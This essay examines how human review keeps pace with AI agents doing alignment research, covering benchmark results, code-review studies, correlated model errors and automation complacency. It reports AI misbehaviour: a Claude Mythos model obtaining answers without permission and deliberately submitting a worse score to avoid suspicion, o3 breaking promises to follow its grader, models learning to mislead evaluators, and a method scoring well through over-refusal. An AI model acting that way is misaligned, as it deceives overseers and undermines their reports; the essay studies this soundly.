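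A higher score on the visible benchmarks also didn't always mean a safer model. The authors ran Petri on four deception methods from different parts of the ranking, using a scale from 1 to 10 on which lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom of the ranking 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The benchmarks did identify some bad methods, but a method's place within the top half of the ranking may have had very little to do with its safety, though the authors tested too few methods to be sure. The Petri results are also limited because Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted the audits and judged them. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

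People read about 25 questions and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark. That is a sensible amount of work, but if 5% of a benchmark's answers were wrong, a sample of 25 would contain no wrong answers 28% of the time.

Safety training can make a model worse at other tasks, so the system also tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval fell entirely below the untrained model's. Instruction-following got worse in all ten of the main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but all ten passed. Because the test had only 200 questions, a run failed only if its score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

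Requiring two intervals not to overlap is a lenient rule. When two scores are about equally noisy, the usual 95% test for a difference needs a gap only 0.71 times as large, or about 8 to 9 points here. The five largest drops all exceed that. The rule is also applied to each run separately. If the training had no effect on instruction-following, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about 1 in 1,000. The runs weren't fully independent, because they used the same questions and only five different models, but even five independent scores would all fall only 1 time in 32. Taken together, the ten results show that the training probably does damage instruction-following. The paper reports this pattern and adds that its limit rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that ability is unchanged.

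A limit also protects only what somebody thought to measure. In a separate week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring version got 48.0, but the system rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check got 21.6. Refusing more requests is the easiest way to look safer, and Chen and colleagues had added a check for it in advance. Without that check, the 48.0 version would have won on its safety score despite being less helpful.

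### More work than people can read

A person who reread all 1,601 methods at two hours each would need 3,202 hours, or about 80 working weeks. The ten teams, running in parallel, could produce that many methods in about two days.

Checking the ten winners would take only 20 hours and doesn't require reading everything. But someone still has to know roughly what is in the rest, because a reviewer can't interpret a winning score without knowing how many attempts came before it, and problems such as the fall in instruction-following are easier to see across many results.

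Speeding up research has limited value unless review speeds up too. Suppose a project takes nine days of work and one day of review. If agents do the work a hundred times faster, the project still takes 1.09 days, which is only about nine times faster overall. Nearly all of that time is review, so a company in a hurry has an obvious reason to do less of it. Anthropic has seen review become a constraint in its own software development. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says human code review "has become a new bottleneck". A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can be merged.

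The best evidence on what happens next comes from ordinary programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, and reached the goal after ten months.

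| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total number of pull requests also grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The number that received a written comment from a person rose by about two thirds, so people were doing more careful reviewing in total. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity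 for careful work, although the figures don't show whether they lacked time or their attention lapsed.

The quality of the code didn't obviously suffer. The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and any gradual decline in how easy the code is to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets.

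The finding about reviewers probably applies to alignment research too, since a person's reading time is limited in either job. The reassuring finding about quality applies less well. When software breaks, users complain and somebody undoes the change. A wrong conclusion about whether a model is honest may cause no visible trouble until much later, so a low rate of retractions would be weak evidence that the research was right.

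### Summaries that save reading

Reviewers could read much less if they had a short, accurate summary of the whole body of research. Chen and colleagues took a step towards this by having AI sort each failure's methods into seven to ten families. They found that 98% of the sycophancy methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a published one. A reviewer who read one method from each family would read 70 to 100 methods. At two hours each, that would take three and a half to five weeks instead of 80.

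This works only if the summary is accurate. The paper also compares how much training data the methods used, taking the numbers from the agents' papers, and cautions that the code may have loaded a different amount. A reviewer can test for such errors by comparing a random sample of summaries with the original code and records. If 5% of the summaries are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong summary. Checking that many takes about three weeks. But the sample would probably miss a single misleading summary among 1,601, even one about the most important result.

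Summaries for a general audience can also omit details that a reviewer needs. In its announcement of the April experiment, Anthropic said it tried the agents' most effective method on Sonnet 4. The technical report describes that method as one of the top-performing ideas and gives it a score of 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. The August study appeared on Anthropic's blog as Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the full paper's title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Both differences are minor, but a reviewer who read only the short versions would be somewhat more confident than the evidence warrants.

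A summary made for reviewers should therefore also report how many attempts the agents made, what failed, which results the monitors rejected and where the raw records are. For the April experiment, it would report the 0.97 result along with the unlimited submissions, the 0.47 on coding and the lack of a significant gain on Sonnet 4. This is easier with agents than with people because, as Wen and colleagues point out, agents' logs record dead ends by default.

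### Proofs that a machine can check

People can check some work without reading most of it. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write such a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took a little under two weeks. The version that Anthropic checked in August was about 13 million lines long. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need about 13 working years to read it. The proof assistant, Lean, checked the steps, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, the mathematical library that Lean's users maintain. A person has to read only that statement, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

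The same approach works for software. A developer states a property that a program should have, an AI writes a proof that the program has it, and the proof assistant checks the proof.

Even after software has checked an AI's proof, someone has to decide whether the AI proved the right thing. Suppose a proof shows that programs built from a certain software library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The programs could still crash on larger inputs or give wrong answers, and a reviewer has to know how people will use the library to judge whether those gaps matter. *Updates* (2026) describes a registry of machine-checked proofs that keeps the statements being proved separate from the proofs, so that software can check the proofs while human experts read the statements and sign off on them.

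In alignment research, proofs could probably help most with the surrounding software. A developer might prove that agents can't read the hidden test data, or that a scoring script follows its specification exactly. But in the deception project, the specification might count a reply as false only if the reply claims success. A script that counted blank replies as honest could then be proven correct, and a person would have to notice that the specification was wrong.

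Many important questions don't have a specification. frmsaul wants AI to take over as much measurable safety research as possible, but still expects people to decide which measures are worth improving. frmsaul's post lists problems that are hard to turn into a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

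## Why errors in AI research escape reviewers

The monitors in Anthropic's August experiment looked for cheating agents. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if no agent sabotages automated alignment research, it could go badly wrong because of mistakes that neither the agents nor the people notice. They expect such mistakes to be harder to find in AI research than in human research.

### A chain of safety assessments

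Suppose a company has established that Agent 1 isn't scheming against its developers. Agent 1 and the company's researchers then work out how to align a more capable Agent 2, and combine their results into a safety assessment. If the assessed risk is low enough, the company deploys Agent 2, which joins the team assessing Agent 3. The company hopes that each step is small enough for the current agent and the researchers to manage.

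People do less of the research at each step. At first they choose the questions and put together the safety assessment themselves. Later the agents also propose the measures and draft the assessment, and people act more like a funding body reading reports from the projects it pays for.

The plan fails if Agent 1 is scheming after all, since it could sabotage the work. It also fails if nobody finds a way to align the next agent, although the company would at least know that. Bowkis and colleagues focus instead on a third case, in which the safety assessment is convincing but wrong.

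Even a small error rate adds up over several generations of agents. If, for illustration, each assessment had a 5% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe agent, the chance of at least one such mistake in five generations would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. That calculation treats the assessments as independent, but mistakes can carry over. If Agent 1 proposes a flawed measure of honesty and reviewers accept it, every later experiment that uses the measure has the same flaw.

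Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers would miss more errors in research done by AI agents. Developers train agents to win approval, agents make unfamiliar mistakes, their results are correlated, they produce more work, and people may not be able to follow some of their arguments.

### Training for approval

As Leike pointed out, training an AI on human judgement teaches it to avoid the errors people notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones reviewers miss.

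Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. The overall catch rate is 110 out of 200, or 55%. Now suppose training eliminates each kind of error at the same rate the reviewer catches it. That leaves 10 obvious errors and 80 subtle ones, and the same reviewer catches 25 of these 90, or 28%. The research has improved, since the number of errors that get through has fallen from 90 to 65, but the catch rate has roughly halved even though the reviewer is as skilled as before.

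The outcome is worse if training also makes the agent more persuasive. In the deception project, reviewers might rate reports lower for listing several explanations for a result, and rarely notice when one is missing. The agent could then learn to omit the possibility that the coding model behaves well only when a task looks like a test. Nobody would have intended this, and the agent needn't be trying to deceive anyone.

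An early experiment seemed to show the effect directly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. After the model was trained this way, human evaluators' error rate in judging its answers rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on questions about a story, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming.

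Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the experiment had serious faults. The training code cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model couldn't have known the answer, and the program that scored the answers during training didn't receive the story. Training under those conditions could teach a model to sound right but could hardly make it more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one of the original paper's three settings and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. They still accept that training for approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but how strong the effect is in practice remains an open question.

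Better evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study of how a model changes during training. It used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. The study tested whether the model would follow its grader (the program that scores its work) against its developers' wishes.

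They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were the other way round. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish a coding task. The copies broke the promise at these rates:

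| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it was more honest than the early version (9% against 24%). A reviewer who tested only that case would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

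Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, about falsifying reports. It also appeared, less consistently, in coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. However, they studied a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the grader was an automatic program rather than a person reading research. The results are good evidence that training can teach a model to follow whatever scores it, but only indirect evidence that an agent's research errors end up where reviewers don't look.

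They also cite a case from Anthropic that is closer to research. A Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar problem in everyday use. The appearance of AI output seems to be improving faster than its quality, especially on work that is hard to check. An AI that continues a project often fails to mention earlier cheating, probably in part because it accepts the earlier AI's write-up. These are an experienced user's impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that an AI reviewer working from write-ups could miss the same problems as a human reviewer.

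### Unfamiliar mistakes

Reviewers look for the kinds of mistakes they have seen people make, but agents may make different ones. Language models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest that this could reveal to them that they are being tested. If the agent in the deception project writes the 400 impossible tasks itself, the coding model might recognise them as AI-written, infer that it is being tested and behave better than usual. A reviewer could read all 400 tasks and find nothing wrong.

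There is some evidence that agents do things people don't expect, such as the shortcuts that surprised the researchers in Anthropic's April experiment. The researchers found and understood those shortcuts, but nobody knows how many unfamiliar mistakes reviewers miss.

### Arguments people can't follow

An agent might defend an alignment method using concepts that people don't have, or rely on patterns it has learned from more data than anyone could read. For example, it might correctly predict which training methods keep small models honest, then recommend one for a much larger model without being able to give a reason a person could follow. The reviewer could then judge the recommendation only by how accurate the agent's past predictions were.

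This is still conjecture. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly. AI help is useful with some long transcripts, but only because of their length.

A long argument can still be checkable, as the machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows, but no proof assistant can check an argument in English about how a future model will behave.

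### Ten papers with one weak point

Agents also produce more research than people can read, as the August experiment showed. This makes it harder to spot individual errors and to see which results depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper in it is correct within its stated uncertainty.

In one example, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten rely on the "persona selection model", roughly the theory that training selects one of the many characters a language model has learned to imitate. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten papers loses its force.

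A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that before reading the ten papers, the company puts the chance that the new agent is unsafe at 20%. Assume also that each paper would always favour a safe agent and would favour an unsafe one half the time. All ten papers favour the agent.

If the papers are independent, an unsafe agent gets ten favourable results with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that the agent is unsafe is now

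(0.2 × 1/1,024) ÷ (0.2 × 1/1,024 + 0.8) ≈ 0.02%

Now suppose that all ten papers share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, the results are favourable whether or not the agent is safe. An unsafe agent then gets ten favourable results with probability 0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1, or about 0.101. The chance that the agent is unsafe becomes

(0.2 × 0.101) ÷ (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 2.5%

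This is about a hundred times higher. Writing more papers of the same kind hardly helps:

| Favourable papers | Chance of an unsafe agent if the papers are independent | Chance if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

After ten papers, one more favourable paper that doesn't need the assumption would halve the risk to about 1.2%. Studying the assumption itself would help more. If that work reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the risk would fall to about 0.3%. A reviewer who spots the assumption can ask for either kind of work.

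It is harder to say how doubtful the assumption is. If the 10% should have been 30%, the risk is 7%, and no experiment in the ten papers shows which figure is right. Safety engineers can map known dependencies as a network of probabilities, but some dependencies are unknown, and any of them can change suddenly. For example, if a new agent learned to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't would become doubtful at once.

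A company could base the assessment on fewer papers, but if an agent chooses them, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead write a few new papers that capture the findings of all the research. A second agent would then test the new papers by trying to predict the original conclusions from them alone. People would have much less to read, but two agents with the same blind spot could do well on this test and both miss a weak assumption in the research.

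### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

AI systems do tend to make the same mistakes, and the evidence for this is the strongest for any of the five reasons. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean identical errors. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

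9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

Kohli estimates that human panels contain four to six independent votes. This comparison favours people, though, because the correct answer was defined as whatever most of the 100 people said, so a mistake most of them shared would have counted as correct.

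Forecasting is closer to a safety assessment because its answers are probabilities. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, since any two forecasters who think an event is unlikely will be wrong in the same direction if it happens.

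Using a checker from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each model accepts a share *p* of false claims and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept a share of

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If two models each accept 30% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 9% of false claims. That share rises to 16.6% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues measured for models from the same family, and to 14.5% if the correlation is 0.26, their figure for models from different families. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with a better one that accepts only 20% of false claims would lower the share from 16.6% to 12.6%. In Gorbett and colleagues' actual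 measurements, using models from different families reduced the share from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and raised it slightly by another.

A more accurate checker is therefore better in this example, but it may not bring the full benefit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more correlated errors.

Reviewers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answer. For example, they can ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models say yes to both questions, they must both be wrong about the same one. In the deception project, a reviewer could ask two AI checkers whether the results show that the model became more honest and, separately, whether the results leave that open. This method can't detect errors when a model's wrong answers are consistent with each other.

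All these studies used short questions with known answers. Their results make it very likely that AI reviewers will share some errors, but nobody has measured how much their errors overlap when AI systems review alignment research.

### Objections

Human research contains errors too. Scientists write to please referees, and a whole field can share a false assumption, as physicists did with the aether. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and claim only that more errors could survive review when agents do the research. Nobody has tested the claim by giving the same reviewers comparable alignment research done by people and by agents. Even if the claim is true, automation could still be worthwhile if the agents produce enough correct results.

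Science also corrects errors when later experiments fail and researchers investigate why. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this works well in physics but less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Alignment may lack safe chances to learn from error, since a mistake might be discovered only after deployment.

This reply is weak for many current failures, because if a chatbot flatters its users, people notice and the company can retrain it. It is much stronger for an agent that could do irreversible harm, or that behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave. Developers can practise on weaker models, but deciding whether the results apply to stronger ones is another fuzzy task.

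Tasks with objective measures avoid much of the problem. A persuasive write-up won't help a method that has to lower the error rate on a hidden test. But even these tasks involve judgment, such as deciding how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. People make most of the important decisions now, and Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over more of them. Their argument is therefore more worrying for the safety assessment than for a single experiment with a well-chosen measure.

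### Where a skilled reviewer helps

Skill probably helps most with unfamiliar mistakes, because once a mistake is known, other reviewers can check for it. After somebody discovers that a file name revealed a test, for example, everyone can check file names. A reviewer who suspects that the coding model recognises AI-written tasks can have people write 50 tasks and compare the results. But somebody has to notice the first odd result, which takes experience of how models behave.

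A good reviewer can also find many shared assumptions and ask for an experiment that doesn't rely on them. Assumptions the reviewer also holds are the hardest to find. Spiro found that the models' biases across five subject areas closely resembled those of human forecasts from before ChatGPT, possibly because the models had learned them from human writing. This is weak evidence, because it covers only five areas and later forecasts showed no such resemblance. But if the models did learn these biases from human writing, human reviewers are less independent of the AI than they might seem.

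Reviewers' skill is a less reliable safeguard when agents are trained to win reviewers' approval, because training can remove the errors that skilled reviewers know how to find and leave the rest. A company could keep some reviewers' ratings out of the training, as Anthropic did with some benchmarks it hid from its agents. Those reviewers would share many of their colleagues' blind spots, but the agents would have had no chance to adapt to blind spots that only the held-out reviewers have.

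Even an expert can read only so much in a day, so when there is too much to review, skill helps little except in choosing what to read. If nobody can follow an argument, the most a skilled reviewer can do is recognise this and refuse to count it as evidence. Bowkis and colleagues propose hiding errors in a collection of papers to find out which kinds reviewers miss.

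## How attention drops when a system is usually right

Automation complacency means monitoring a system less closely because it is usually right. It can lead reviewers to miss errors they are able to find. Suppose the reviewer of the deception project has approved 50 sound reports from the agent in a row, and the 51st contains the faulty scoring script. The reviewer could find the blank replies in an afternoon, but instead reads the summary, checks two of the numbers and approves the report in ten minutes.

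Suppose an AI checker reads the code first and reports no problems, so the reviewer doesn't open the script. Or suppose the checker wrongly calls a sound result a fluke, and the reviewer rejects it without redoing the calculation. Both are examples of automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice, or on the lack of a warning, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it is an omission error, and acting on the machine's wrong advice is a commission error.

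Both lapses can occur without any loss of skill. Most of the evidence for them comes from aviation and medicine, and some of it applies to alignment research better than the rest.

### An impossible task

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote that designers of factories and aircraft automate whatever they can and leave people with the remaining tasks, which usually include watching for the machine to fail. Bainbridge thought people couldn't do this, citing experiments in which even highly motivated people lost concentration within about half an hour when watching a display on which very little happened. An alarm can detect failures instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators keep a written log so that they would pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Code reviewers can probably also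 tick a box that says "I have read the code" without having paid attention to it.

She also saw a deeper problem. A company installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. The operator can't follow every decision at the machine's speed, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the job because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has little basis for judging the results either.

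The half-hour limit applies only loosely to research, because a report stays on the screen and a reviewer can take a break and come back to it. The deeper problem applies much more closely, at least where companies use agents because the agents do better research than people.

Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. She noticed that a control system can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to fix. The scoring script in the deception project also hid a fault, by counting blank replies as honest. If the script had stopped with an error message at the first blank reply, the reviewer wouldn't have needed to be vigilant to catch the problem.

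### Complacency in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiments to measure how complacency affects performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

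After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. But when participants only had to watch for malfunctions, they caught them very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

So people could see the failures, but they missed them when they also had to steer and manage fuel. Presumably they had shifted their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it, which is reasonable. A research reviewer with 30 more reports waiting is in a similar position, and will probably spend the time on whichever report looks most doubtful. The simulator sessions were too short to show what happens to a reviewer over months.

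### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) reviewed experiments in which computers gave people advice, and pooled four from medicine. Three tested how well people read heart traces, and one tested how well they spotted errors in drug orders. People shown wrong computer output made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for people without it. After weighting the studies, Goddard estimated that wrong output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

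The 42% also means that many of the people who agreed with a wrong machine would have made the same mistake alone. A clearer measure of the advice's effect compares each person's answer before and after receiving it. In four other studies, people changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 6% to 11% of cases.

Even so, the computer often helped on balance. In one of those four studies, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%. Since 7% of answers went from right to wrong, about 28% must have gone from wrong to right. A company that looked only at the totals would see a large improvement but wouldn't know that some correct answers had become wrong.

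### Whether experience protects people

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. They found that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and that the bias also affects teams.

Other evidence is less discouraging. Goddard found several studies in which people with more experience of the task were less likely to accept wrong advice. In another study, though, experience with the system made people monitor it less well. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, cites a flight simulation in which people who had been warned about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than people who hadn't. The findings are compatible if warnings and experience reduce the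 bias but don't eliminate it.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the medical review *Augmentation or erosion* describes, fits that reading. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated these shares of the mammograms correctly:

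| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The same radiologists produced the results in both columns, so a difference in skill can't explain the drop. The most experienced radiologists scored less than three points higher than the least experienced when the AI's suggestions were right, and almost 26 points higher when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital that compared its staff only on cases the AI got right would have concluded that experience hardly mattered.

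The table overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions presumably raised the figures in the first column. A group with no suggestions would be a fairer comparison. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a good product's would be. For alignment research, the experiment suggests that experienced reviewers will be better at resisting an AI's wrong conclusions but will still accept many of them.

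### Reviewing what language models write

In a trial reported in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. One randomly chosen group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically serious mistakes. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, and those exposed to the mistakes scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course was therefore not enough to protect them, but since everyone had taken it, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

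In a smaller experiment, 20 radiology residents received risk estimates from a language model. According to *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the odds of automation bias among the more senior residents were 0.09 times those among the juniors. If a junior resident followed a wrong estimate half the time, a senior one would do so about 8% of the time. The benefit of seniority was far larger than in the mammogram experiment, but with only 20 residents its size is very uncertain.

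People rely less on a language model when they see it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 people make diagrams with an AI that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who observed more errors used it less. This is reassuring for diagrams, where mistakes are often visible, but an error that nobody notices can't reduce trust. If training an agent for reviewers' approval mainly removes the errors they notice, their trust in it will grow faster than its reliability.

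A better AI can lead to worse decisions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

There is also evidence of the opposite mistake, trusting AI too little. In one trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. In another study, radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious could therefore make them reject good research. They need to work out which reports deserve suspicion, which is much harder than being more suspicious of all of them.

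### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

When people search for something, they miss a larger share of cases if it is rare than if it is common, even if it looks the same. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations* (2026) describes it among people who label data for AI training. For example, when few blood cells in a set are of the type they are looking for, labellers answer "no" more often and miss more of those cells.

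A standard model of decision-making shows how this can happen without any loss of skill or effort. Suppose each report makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Suspicion averages 0 for sound reports and 2 for flawed ones, and in both groups it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer rejects any report that exceeds some threshold. If a share *p* of the reports are flawed, the threshold that gives the fewest wrong verdicts is

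1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)

| Share of reports with an error | Best threshold | Flawed reports caught | Sound reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

In every row, the reviewer is equally good at telling flawed reports from sound ones. But when errors are rare, a slightly suspicious report is almost certainly sound, so a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible lets it through.

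If a missed error does more damage than a false alarm, the reviewer should flag more reports, even if that means being right less often. If it does 99 times as much damage, the best threshold at a 1% error rate is 1.0 again, and the reviewer catches 84% of the flawed reports. In every 100 reports, the reviewer then raises about 16 false alarms and catches, on average, less than one real error. A reviewer who has to defend each false alarm to a busy colleague will probably start raising the threshold.

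### When less checking makes sense

Checking takes time that people could spend on something else. It pays only if

chance of an error × chance of catching it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes one day and an undetected error would waste 20 days of later work. If 10% of reports contain an error and the reviewer catches 80% of them, the average check saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 days, more than the day it takes. If 1% contain an error and the reviewer catches 40% of them, it saves 0.08 days, or under 40 minutes. An error would have to waste more than 250 days for the check to save more time than it takes. Reviewers who check less in that situation are using their time sensibly rather than being complacent.

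The product of the first two terms is the share of checks that find an error, which a company can measure. In this example, that share falls to a twentieth of what it was, from 8 in 100 to 0.4 in 100, even though the agents' error rate falls only to a tenth. A company that judges its agents by what reviewers find would think they had improved twice as much as they had, and might cut back on checking too far.

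A low count could also mean either that the agents make few errors or that the reviewers miss most of them. If the reviewers are the problem, the company should improve the checks before it abandons them. It has to test separately whether the reviewers are still paying attention.

The harm from missed errors depends on how many there are and how much harm each one does. If 100 outputs contain 10 errors and the reviewer catches 80% of them, the reviewer misses 2. If they contain 1 error and the catch rate drops to 40%, the reviewer misses 0.6 on average. For the same number of outputs, total harm then falls unless each missed error does more than about 3.3 times (2 ÷ 0.6) as much harm as before. The reviewer also misses more errors than before if the agents produce more than 3.3 times as many outputs at the lower error rate. The lapse in attention triples the number of missed errors, since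 a reviewer who still caught 80% would miss only 0.2 per 100 outputs.

An error that survives in a routine experiment wastes a few weeks of someone's time, as it would have before, so there is often no reason to think it does 3.3 times as much harm. But an error in a safety assessment could lead a company to deploy an unsafe agent, which might then help to assess the next one. Later agents are also more capable, so wrongly trusting one of them could do more damage than wrongly trusting an earlier one. And the errors that survive are probably subtler, which gives them longer to spread into other work before anyone finds them. Nobody can put a precise number on this, but an unsafe deployment is surely much more than 3.3 times as harmful as a wasted month.

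A company could therefore reasonably check fewer routine experiments and spend the time on the safety assessment. But it is hard to know which experiments are routine. The report on false claims of success looks routine, for example, but somebody could later cite it as evidence that the model is honest.

### Keeping reviewers attentive

The flight simulator experiment suggests that people watch a system more closely when its reliability changes. But Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which computer help made operators perform worse, because they still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added work.

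A company could avoid this by varying what the AI checker does, without making the checker less accurate. On some days it might check the code and leave the statistics to the reviewer, and on other days do the reverse. Each reviewer would then regularly have a part of the report that nobody else had looked at. This suggestion extrapolates from half-hour simulator sessions, and reviewers might learn to check only the part assigned to them.

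In the same experiment, people with no competing tasks caught failures well even when the automation was reliable. This suggests giving reviewers fewer reports and uninterrupted time to read them. That is probably the simplest remedy, but it conflicts with the reason for automating the research, which is to produce more of it.

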